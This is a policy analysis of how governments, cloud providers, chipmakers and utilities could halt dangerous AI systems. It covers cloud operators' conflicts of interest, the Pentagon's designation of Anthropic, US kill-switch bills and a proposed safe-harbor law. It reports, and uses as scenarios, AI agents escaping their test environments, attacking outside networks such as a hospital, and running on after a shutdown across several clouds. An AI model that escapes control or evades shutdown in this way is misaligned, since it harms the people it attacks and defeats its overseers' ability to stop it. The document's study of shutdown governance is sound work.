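The Chinese examples don't settle the matter, because Beijing gave up little in any of them. It had long disliked bitcoin, and refusing Nvidia's chips helped Chinese chipmakers. A dangerous system that the state regarded as a national achievement would be a harder test. Officials would probably act quickly against a model that spread banned political content or threatened Chinese hospitals, but they might be slower to act against one that was attacking a rival country.

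A private provider also has a financial reason to keep a dangerous system running, but another company or a court may be able to intervene. When the state is the owner, customer and regulator, fewer outsiders can overrule it. The Gulf is a partial exception, because the US government can still pressure Gulf AI companies.

### The limits of central command

Local governments compete for data centers and may not want to close them. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering electricity discounts of up to 50% to data centers that used Chinese chips. Under the Emergency Response Law, a local government that courted a data center may also be the first responsible for stopping it.

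Local officials can also hide problems from Beijing, which can't order a halt to something it doesn't know about. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had supported a bitcoin-mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and got local departments to falsify figures to conceal the mining.

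State Grid also doesn't serve the whole country. China Southern Power Grid supplies Guizhou and a provincial company supplies western Inner Mongolia, both major data-center hubs. The central government could direct these companies too, but it would have to send the order to whichever one supplies the data center.

Beijing has less control over computing abroad. Article 2 of the Cybersecurity Law applies to networks in mainland China, not to a data center in Malaysia where a Chinese company rents chips. The Chinese government could tell the company to stop its work there, and the company would probably obey. If it didn't, or if its AI agents had escaped its control, Chinese officials couldn't order a Malaysian utility to cut the power and would need help from Malaysia or the data center's operator. The US government might have more influence over that operator than China does, under its November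 rule.

Published models are even harder to control centrally. China could order its developers to stop publishing new ones, but it couldn't turn off copies that others already hold abroad, such as the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face ran in July.

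## Should private firms hold this power?

The best reason to rely on suppliers is that a cloud provider can stop a dangerous AI within minutes, even if its developer denies that anything is wrong. The main objection is that nobody chose cloud providers to decide which AI systems are dangerous, and they have little evidence and large financial interests. Their power is easiest to defend when they shut down a few machines for a few days to stop an attack already under way.

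### The case for relying on suppliers

The argument for reliance has four premises:

- Suppliers can act within minutes.
- They exist now, so nobody has to pass a law or build anything first.
- There are several of them, so one can act if another doesn't.
- They can act without the developer admitting a fault.

Speed is an advantage of cloud operators in particular, because utilities and chipmakers can rarely stop a running model quickly.

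Cloud operators do hold shutdown switches now, but Anthropic is trying to depend less on these companies. It is developing a program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the land, power and operations and Anthropic leases the capacity. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, Anthropic wants to rely less on suppliers that compete with it. Anthropic has also written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which should make it easier to work around a halt by any one supplier.

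Having several suppliers protects a developer from one supplier's mistake, but a complete halt then needs all of them to act.

The most valuable premise is that suppliers don't need the developer's agreement. In July OpenAI restarted its hacking tests one day before its agents got out again. A company that has spent billions on a model has reasons to explain away an alarm, and a supplier could act on a victim's report without waiting for the developer to accept it. But even if all four premises are true, the supplier might still do nothing, because it also has to know about the danger and want to stop it.

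### Cloudflare and the Daily Stormer

A government official who closes a business acts under a law, usually has to give reasons and can lose in court. A cloud provider that cuts off a customer on its own judgment has no public mandate. It may have to notify the customer, but it has no general duty to explain itself to the people who lose service. Its only evidence may be traffic patterns and complaints.

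Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, faced a similar problem in August 2017 when it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, noted that Cloudflare's terms let it drop any customer at its “sole discretion” and wrote that the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. In an email to staff, he said that he had woken up “in a bad mood,” that the decision was arbitrary, and that nobody should have that kind of power, according to ITPro's *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer*. He thought that law enforcement should deal with illegal content, as CircleID (2017) reports.

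The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that companies like Cloudflare often have few competitors, and that people would soon use the same tactic against groups they disliked. It pointed to past and present efforts to suppress the NAACP and Black Lives Matter, according to Fortune (2017). Despite its misgivings, Cloudflare used the power again two years later, when it dropped the message board 8chan. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince appealed to the rule of law to explain the company's policies, but Cloudflare was still making the decision.

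The first requests to drop the Daily Stormer came from hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way so that they could knock the site offline, according to LINX's *Cloudflare critiques own decision not to serve Daily Stormer*. Cloud providers could face similar pressure over AI. A criminal or competitor might send a convincing false report to get a model shut down.

The comparison with Cloudflare has limits. Cloudflare was judging speech that anyone could read, whereas breaking into a hospital's computers is conduct, which a provider can stop without deciding which opinions are acceptable. But an AI provider usually has less evidence than Cloudflare did, and a broad halt would also cut off people who use the same model for lawful work.

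### An ordinary right of business

Others would say that businesses ordinarily have a right to refuse service. American companies may generally choose their customers, a cloud customer has agreed to the provider's terms, and no company should have to let its machines be used in an attack. This argument is persuasive when the customer can go elsewhere. Electric utilities have a duty to serve largely because their customers can't switch to another supplier. A start-up that needs a few hundred accelerators can probably find another cloud, but a frontier developer may be unable to replace its largest supplier.

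Even a complete right to refuse service would be a poor reason for the public to rely on suppliers, because a company with that right could still keep serving a customer for any reason.

### Suppliers' stakes in developers

The large suppliers own parts of the developers they might have to halt, and most of them also sell competing models.

| Supplier | Investments in developers or their hosts | Competing models |
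|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6 percent of Anthropic, worth about $161 billion | Nova |
| Google | 13.4 percent of Anthropic, worth about $147 billion | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and a much smaller stake in Anthropic | MAI |
| Nvidia | Shares in Anthropic, and investments in OpenAI and CoreWeave | Nemotron |
| SpaceX | No known stake in Anthropic or OpenAI | Grok |

The Amazon and Google figures come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and use the offering price of $83 a share. Microsoft's OpenAI stake is the July estimate mentioned earlier. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares that accompanied the public offering.

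Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a strong reason to leave Anthropic's systems running. If Amazon suspended Anthropic for three days and the news cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent, Amazon's stake would lose about $16 billion. Three days of Anthropic's fees to Amazon come to about $90 million, if its minimum commitment is spread evenly over ten years. Amazon would also lose its cut of the Claude subscriptions it resells. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

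Amazon could afford a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put Amazon's stake in the company at about 5 percent of Amazon's market value, so the fall would cost Amazon's shareholders around half a percent of the value of their shares. That loss probably wouldn't stop Amazon from acting on clear proof of an attack, but it could encourage Amazon to wait when the evidence is ambiguous.

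A supplier can also profit from halting a competitor that has done nothing wrong. Suppose a halt moves $50 billion of value from Anthropic to other AI companies, and Google's Gemini captures a third of it. Google gains about $16.7 billion through Gemini and loses $6.7 billion on its Anthropic shares, for a net gain of about $10 billion. Under these assumptions, Google profits whenever Gemini captures more than 13.4 percent of what Anthropic loses. Amazon would need Nova to capture more than 14.6 percent, which seems less likely because Nova is a weaker competitor. The example leaves out lost fees and assumes that customers switch to another model. If the halt made them distrust AI, Google could lose on both Anthropic and Gemini.

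We can't count on these interests canceling out. Whether Google would gain or lose from a halt depends on how well Gemini is selling, which has nothing to do with how dangerous Anthropic's model is.

SpaceX could use the machines itself. According to the filing quoted by Willison, it trains Grok 5 at Colossus II, where it also rents capacity to Anthropic. Musk, who claims a right to reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, called the company “evil” three months before he leased it Colossus 1. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, quotes the investor Gene Munster, who gave the deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years and saw Musk as the main risk: “He can change his mind.” But Anthropic's rent appears to be about a third of SpaceX's revenue, so Musk has a large incentive to keep the deal.

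Anthropic acknowledges in its *Form S-1* (2026) that its conflicts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate," and warns that these companies may favor their own computing needs or those of competitors they have invested in. According to the filing, Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting stock. That limits their influence over how Anthropic runs itself, but Amazon can turn off its own servers without a vote.

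### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Another argument for leaving shutdown power with private suppliers is that their independence from the government makes it harder for officials to misuse that power. The Pentagon tested that independence in 2026, when it wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military “may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic,” as Breaking Defense (2026) reports.

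Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, and renting machines to Anthropic is commercial activity. Read literally, the post would have made each of them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If all three had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing, even though the dispute was about limits on how its models could be used and the models hadn't attacked anything. Lawfare, in its notes on a court hearing, calls this a "secondary boycott," which means pressuring a company through the businesses that deal with it.

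Hegseth's formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, issued on March 3 under two purchasing laws, was much narrower. It let the Pentagon bar Anthropic's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Amazon couldn't use Claude in its Pentagon work, but it could keep renting machines to Anthropic. A government lawyer later conceded in court that Hegseth's post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global.

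Two courts reached opposite results on the designation because they applied different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked Hegseth's post and one version of the designation. On August 27 she ruled that this version was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other version, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Lin read the law she applied as requiring a bad motive, while the appeals court found no such requirement in the other law.

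Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The ruling covers only Defense Department work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), so neither court has approved a general ban on supplying Anthropic.

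Anthropic's suppliers don't seem to have abandoned it. Amazon signed its ten-year deal in April, and SpaceX, a large military contractor, leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May. But Judge Lin had already blocked Hegseth's order by then, so we don't know what the suppliers would have done if the order had stayed in force. One with billions of dollars in military contracts might have dropped Anthropic before any court ruled.

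The appeals court's reasoning could also cause trouble for suppliers that try to use shutdown power responsibly. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse military tasks, and held that the risk depends on “what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it.” The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A cloud provider that can switch off the servers running a military system could interrupt it even more directly. If the provider announced that it would halt any AI it considered dangerous, the Pentagon might try to designate the provider a supply chain risk too, though no agency is known to have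 suggested this.

Seventeen former national security officials, from administrations of both parties, told the court that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons later. They warned that the ruling would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor," according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Private ownership of shutdown power therefore gives only limited protection against political misuse. Even if the government cannot order a shutdown directly, it can threaten a supplier's other business until the supplier carries one out.

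### A mistaken halt and a missed emergency

Suppose a hospital's security company tells a cloud provider that machines rented by a developer are breaking into the hospital's network. The provider calls the developer, whose staff say this is an authorized security test.

In one version, the staff are right. The hospital ordered the test and forgot to tell its security company. The provider doesn't believe the staff and suspends the developer's cluster for three days. The developer loses sales, its customers lose a service they depend on, and the provider may be sued.

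In the other version, the staff are wrong, because an agent has left its test environment and is attacking a real hospital. The provider believes them and leaves the machines running, so the attack continues for days. This doesn't break the provider's contract with the developer.

The provider has the same evidence in both versions, so it needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *F* be the cost of a mistaken halt, and *M* the extra cost of failing to halt a real attack. Halting has the lower expected cost when

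*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a mistaken halt costs $400 million and a missed attack costs $9.6 billion, the provider should halt once the probability of danger passes 4 percent. If the missed attack would cost only $1.6 billion, the threshold rises to 20 percent. A higher probability of danger makes the evidence more likely to pass the threshold but doesn't change the threshold itself.

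These costs fall on different people, however.

| Who | Mistaken halt | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Lost fees and possibly damages | Harm to its reputation, and claims that the developer may have to cover |
| Developer | Lost sales and customers | Lawsuits and possibly penalties |
| Developer's customers | Interrupted work, often without compensation | Little, unless the AI attacks them too |
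| The hospital and its patients | Little, unless they use the halted service | Most of the harm |

A provider that considers only its own costs will not halt an AI system at the threshold that is best for everyone. Suppose a mistaken halt costs it $300 million in fees and damages, while a missed emergency costs it $50 million in lost business. It will wait until it is about 86 percent sure there is an emergency, although a halt is worthwhile for society at 4 percent.

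If the provider sells a competing model, its threshold for halting a rival can fall too low. Suppose it expects to win $350 million of business from the halted developer. Even a mistaken halt leaves it $50 million better off, so it profits from halting however weak the evidence is. The prospect of an antitrust lawsuit would weaken this incentive, but a provider that acted alone might not face one.

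Even a provider with no interests of its own would make many mistakes if real emergencies are rare. Suppose one suspicious case in 1,000 is a real attack, and the provider's test catches 90 percent of real attacks but also flags 1 percent of harmless cases. Then only about 8 percent of flagged cases are real attacks. That is above the 4 percent threshold, so the provider should halt every time the test flags a case, even though about 11 of every 12 halts will be mistakes.

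The hardest problem for anyone who wants to rely on suppliers is that a shutdown policy can do the least expected harm overall and still repeatedly harm customers who did nothing wrong. Those customers could reasonably ask who gave the provider the right to do this and who will pay for the damage.

### Backstops, short halts and later review

As a compromise, a supplier could contact the developer first and act only if the developer couldn't stop the system or show within a fixed time that it was harmless. The limit could be the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its own staff. It makes sense to give the developer the first chance because it can usually halt one model with less damage. But this works only if the developer has to produce evidence. If a supplier had only asked OpenAI's on-call staff in June, they might have said there was no need to stop the hacking tests.

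Governments and developers could also come to depend on private firms as a backstop and neglect their own preparations. Lubin and Marinotti see a similar danger in Microsoft's takedowns.

Another compromise is to allow only narrow and short halts. In the hospital example, suppose the provider could disconnect the suspected machines from the internet at a cost of $20 million instead of $400 million, but with only a 50 percent chance of stopping a real attack. The threshold would fall from 4 percent to about 0.4 percent. Evidence too weak to justify shutting down a whole cluster could therefore still justify isolating a few machines. The provider could widen the halt if the attack continued.

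A narrow halt also limits how much a provider can gain by abusing its power. Google couldn't win many of Anthropic's customers by isolating 20 servers for a day. But a one-day halt that the provider can renew indefinitely could do as much damage as a long one, so renewals need to be limited too. Narrow halts work poorly if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere.

A third group of proposals would let providers cut off service first and face an independent review afterward. The provider would have to explain its decision publicly within days, which it doesn't have to do now, and the reviewer could require it to restore service or pay compensation. This wouldn't delay an urgent shutdown, but it would help a small company less if the company went bankrupt before the review ended.

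Review could also make providers too reluctant to halt AI systems if it punished every halt that turned out to be unnecessary. In the example above, 11 out of 12 halts by a good provider would be unnecessary. The reviewer should ask whether the halt was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, and a public fund could compensate customers harmed by reasonable mistakes. The reviewer should also examine serious warnings that a provider deliberately ignored, because otherwise a provider could avoid review by never halting anything.

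## Writing the power into law

Lawmakers can write suppliers' shutdown power into law in at least three ways. A safe harbor permits a supplier to halt a system and protects it from lawsuits if it acts under stated conditions. An emergency mandate requires a supplier to halt a system when an authorized official orders it. A readiness rule requires a supplier to maintain the ability to halt a system, and perhaps to practice doing so, even if no order comes. The main American bills of 2026 use mandates and readiness rules, but they put almost all the duties on developers.

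### What each design changes

| Design | Right to act | Knowledge | Will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Can override a contract that forbids suspension | Adds nothing by itself | Makes a mistaken halt cheaper |
| Emergency mandate | Supplies a binding order | Comes from the official, if the official has it | Punishes refusal |
| Readiness rule | Adds nothing | Makes the supplier learn which machines do what | Adds little, though practice may make staff less hesitant |

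A safe harbor would lead a provider to act much sooner, but still not soon enough for society. In the earlier example, a provider stood to lose $300 million from a mistaken halt and $50 million from a missed emergency, so it waited until it was about 86 percent sure of an emergency. If a safe harbor removed the damages for a mistaken halt and left only $30 million in lost fees, the provider would act at 30 / (30 + 50), or about 38 percent. The best threshold for society in that example was 4 percent, and a missed emergency would have to cost the provider $720 million to bring it down to that level.

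An emergency mandate avoids this problem because the official makes the decision, but officials can't order anyone to stop an attack they don't know about. Readiness rules address a different failure, incomplete shutdowns. OpenAI thought it had shut down every workload of the model family behind the July attack, then found another version running six days later.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. After a "covered incident," the department could order a company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. Such incidents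 include a system that interferes with its own shutdown, and unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would get no direct access to its servers.

The bill covers a company only if it meets all of these tests:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, or a product that incorporates one.
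- It offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It took in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A utility meets none of these conditions, and Nvidia doesn't meet them by selling chips. CoreWeave probably doesn't meet them by renting machines to OpenAI, because OpenAI operates the models. Amazon is a harder case, since it sells access to Claude through Bedrock. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds account for 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which would be about $5 billion in the second quarter. Amazon could easily pass $500 million a year if the whole price counts as its revenue, but less easily if only its cut counts. If it did, it might have to be able to switch off the Claude service it sells, but not the clusters it rents to Anthropic.

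Homeland Security could try to close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definition of a covered company every year. But a pure landlord or utility could argue that Congress wrote the law for companies that operate AI, and a court might agree.

The bill also gives companies 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, so it could have waited until August 4. It might also have argued that it didn't have to report the attack at all, because the bill excludes events within "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were taking part in a hacking test. The better reading is that breaking into another company was no longer part of the test, and Congress should say so in the bill.

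A company that obeyed a shutdown order would get no immunity or compensation under the bill, and the order would have no fixed end date. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the department did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the bill is needed because “no law guarantees” that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. The bill mostly does not address whether developers' cloud providers can shut those systems down, which no law guarantees either.

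### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a stronger mandate. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behavior, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

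The commerce secretary could act before an incident, unlike Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. The secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too close. Courts could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A federal court in Washington could review the order.

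The secretary would address the order to the developer, but it would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. Anyone bound by the order could owe up to $10 million for each day they violated it. A willful violator could go to prison for up to 10 years.

This wording closely follows Rule 65, the federal court rule on injunctions, which extends them to people in "active concert or participation" with a defendant. Two cases under that rule suggest how far the bill might reach. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a federal court in New York held that an injunction against a pirate music site bound Cloudflare, which knew about the injunction and kept providing services to the site. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court held that merely failing to remove users' defamatory posts was not enough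 to bind a website to an injunction.

A cloud company is more like Cloudflare, because the suspended model can't run unless the company keeps providing its service. The case is clearest against Amazon if it keeps selling a suspended model through Bedrock, and fairly strong against a host that knows which cluster is training the model. It is weaker if the host can't tell which of the developer's clusters is involved, because the host then knows about the order but not about its own part in breaking it. The case is weaker still against a utility that supplies a whole campus under its duty to serve. Nvidia finished its part when it sold the chips, although it might have to stop providing engineers to help with the suspended training run.

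Section 8 could therefore give some cloud providers a right they now lack. An order that bound CoreWeave, for example, would probably count as the binding demand it needs to suspend OpenAI. But if the order named only OpenAI, CoreWeave would have to decide whether it was participating. It could face penalties for wrongly keeping the machines on, or a claim for breach of contract for wrongly turning them off. Congress could remove most of this doubt by letting the secretary name suppliers in the order and specify which machines they must stop.

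The bill would also give the government more information about catastrophic risks. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, an outside organization that checks how the developer manages those risks. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Verifiers would see far more than a cloud provider can, but 72 hours is a long time to wait once an attack has begun.

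Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Section 8 gives suppliers no immunity. An auditor who carelessly missed a dangerous model would have more legal protection than a cloud company that stopped one.

Another clause makes section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, so the two bills could conflict if Congress passed both. A later law on shutdown orders to cloud companies would need one. The clause might also have prevented an order like the June export controls on Anthropic, but Commerce could have argued that its reason was foreign military use.

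### The Emergency Button Act and the state of the bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. As he described it, developers would decide when to use the switch, and the bill doesn't appear to bind their suppliers. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected because he thought it would cause delay.

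Paul's example is a fair objection to a vaguely worded mandate, but it applies much less to the two House bills, which set high size thresholds. The idea also has some support in the industry. *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that society might “eventually pass rules around” kill switches.

| Bill | Companies it names | Effect on suppliers | Status in September 2026 |
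|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Those that run and sell very large AI systems | Covers some clouds that resell such systems | Introduced in the House, no vote |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Frontier developers | Could bind those that knowingly take part in suspended activity | In House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers that sell advanced models | Apparently none | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate |

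LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act from both parties. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the Hugging Face attack when the sponsors announced the bill, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Despite its bipartisan support, the bill did not get a quick vote. Senators expected none of the Senate's AI bills to move soon, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The House was about to break until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

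WLRN also describes the planned Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask a federal standards agency for guidelines on tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. This could help cloud providers with their main weakness, the difficulty of identifying whose agent they are looking at, though the act would not shut anything down.

### California's attempt to bind cluster operators

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that put shutdown duties directly on cloud companies. It covered anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 accelerators at 10¹⁵ operations a second each.

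When a customer used enough computing to train one of the very large models the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

- identify the customer and its business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records, including the internet addresses the customer used
- be able to promptly shut down all resources the customer was using to train or operate models

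SB 1047 would therefore have required operators to be ready to use the switch, and would have helped them get some of the knowledge they needed to use it. It didn't tell them when to use it or give them immunity for doing so. CoreWeave could have complied with the bill and still signed a contract promising never to suspend OpenAI over an attack.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He was disputing which AI the law should cover, and largely didn't address the case for giving cluster operators duties. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents but doesn't include the duties on cluster operators. Newsom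 issued an order on AI in September 2026, but a governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so a general duty on private cloud companies would normally need a new law.

The FRONTIER Act would probably still allow a state shutdown law. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers over transparency, audits and incident reports, but shutdown capability isn't on that list. A state could therefore try again to enact SB 1047's shutdown duty, though the bill's rules on customer records might be open to challenge when the cloud company also develops AI.

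### Existing laws to borrow from

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own networks for threats or sharing technical information about them. Sharing is voluntary, and the act includes an antitrust exemption. The act also authorizes companies to defend their own systems, but it doesn't protect them from lawsuits over those defensive measures. So it wouldn't protect a cloud provider that shut down a customer because of shared information. A law on AI shutdowns could copy the protection and extend it to narrow halts. It should also last longer. The 2015 act expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it with short extensions, one of which ran to September 30, 2026. A provider would have to check that the protection was in force before relying on it.

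Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, companies can submit anti-terrorism products and services to Homeland Security for review, and approval limits what victims can claim from the company after an attack. The company must carry a set amount of insurance, which normally becomes the limit on its liability. A cloud provider could likewise submit its shutdown procedure for review and get protection if it followed that procedure. But the protection depends on Homeland Security deciding that an event was an act of terrorism, which is a weakness because a provider needs to know the rules before it has to decide whether to stop an attack. After the Las Vegas shooting of 2017, the casino company MGM claimed protection although the department had made no such decision, and the parties settled before a court resolved the question.

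American copyright law has a more practical model. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, a website host doesn't owe damages for a user's infringement if it promptly removes the material after a proper notice and meets certain other conditions. The host is also protected from the user's claims if it removes the material in good faith, tells the user and follows the rules for putting it back. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages. Section 512 is close to what a cloud provider needs, because it protects the host against claims from both the victim and the customer. But the host normally restores the material 10 to 14 business days after the user objects, unless the copyright owner sues. That would be far too long to keep a frontier developer's cluster shut down.

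The best models for readiness come from banking. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, puts technology suppliers that banks depend on under direct supervision. The first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European arms of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud businesses. Supervisors can demand information, inspect sites and make recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using a supplier. Britain's similar system for "critical third parties" requires designated suppliers to test how they would handle severe disruptions.

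These rules aim to keep services running, while a shutdown duty would require suppliers to stop them. But much of the preparation is the same: a supplier has to map which customers depend on which systems, keep emergency contacts and rehearse with the people it would need to call. The mapping would also show which hospitals and banks a shutdown might hurt.

Britain is also extending this approach beyond banking. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate most data centers of at least 1 MW and let ministers give directions to regulated companies when national security requires it. A proposed British amendment deals specifically with shutting down data centers. In an emergency, data center staff would find an explicit power easier to follow than a general one, provided the law specified who could use it and for how long.

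### A possible law for cloud providers

The following design combines a narrow safe harbor with a readiness rule. It applies to cloud operators because they can act fastest and most precisely. Utilities would keep their ordinary duties, including those under emergency rules such as Texas Senate Bill 6.

1. **Trigger.** A system on the provider's machines appears to be breaking into, damaging or disabling other people's computers right now. The provider needs two independent pieces of evidence, such as a victim's logs and its own traffic records. A model's dangerous abilities are not enough.
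2. **Who may ask.** The victim, the developer or a designated government agency can make a request. A competitor can supply evidence but can't make one unless it is the victim. Anyone who knowingly makes a false request pays for the damage.
3. **First call.** The provider gives the developer 30 minutes to stop the system or produce evidence that it is harmless. A bare assurance doesn't count. The provider can skip the call if lives are at immediate risk.
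4. **Permitted steps.** The provider disconnects the suspected machines from the internet. If the attack continues, it may turn them off, and then suspend the whole cluster. It must preserve the customer's data and the evidence.
5. **Time limit.** The halt ends after 72 hours unless a court or authorized agency extends it. The provider can't restart the clock for the same incident.
6. **Notice.** The provider immediately tells the customer what it stopped and why, and publishes a short account within 10 days.
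7. **Immunity.** Neither the customer nor anyone else can win damages for a halt that the provider carried out reasonably and in good faith. The provider loses this protection if it exceeds the permitted steps or uses the halt to win the customer's business.
8. **Compensation.** A fund pays documented losses from reasonable mistakes, up to a limit.
9. **Review.** Independent reviewers examine every halt within 30 days, along with serious requests that the provider refused.
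10. **Drill.** Once a year, the provider isolates a small group of live machines with the customer's cooperation and reports how long it took.

The safe harbor would have to override contracts, or CoreWeave would still be bound by its promise to OpenAI. It would protect each provider's own decision to halt but wouldn't authorize providers to agree on a joint halt. They could seek a section 708 agreement for that.

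The fund needn't be enormous if most halts stay narrow. In the earlier example, isolating a few machines cost $20 million, and 11 of every 12 halts by a careful provider were mistakes. At 12 such halts a year, the fund would pay about $220 million for the 11 mistaken ones, which a levy of 0.2 percent on $110 billion of cloud revenue from AI would cover. One mistaken halt of a whole cluster, at $400 million, would use up almost two years of the levy, so the fund needs a limit on each payment.

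### Testing the design on a hospital attack

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and attacks a hospital from 20 servers at a large American cloud. It also holds stolen credentials for a second American cloud and has rented a server in a country without such a law.

| Time | What happens | Where the design could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | The attack begins | No outsider has noticed |
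| 3:00 a.m. | The hospital's security company sends its logs to the first cloud | A small hospital might notice only on Monday |
| 3:30 a.m. | The cloud's traffic records match, and it calls the developer | If the attack came through a relay, the records might identify only the relay |
| 4:00 a.m. | The developer says this is an authorized test but can't show the hospital's permission | A forged permission could delay the halt |
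| 4:05 a.m. | The cloud disconnects the 20 servers and notifies the developer | It may have missed other machines |
| 4:30 a.m. | The attack resumes from the second cloud | The first cloud has no power there |
| 6:00 a.m. | The second cloud checks the evidence and disconnects the agent | Its staff might be slower or more doubtful |
| After 6:00 a.m. | The foreign server keeps attacking | The law doesn't reach it |

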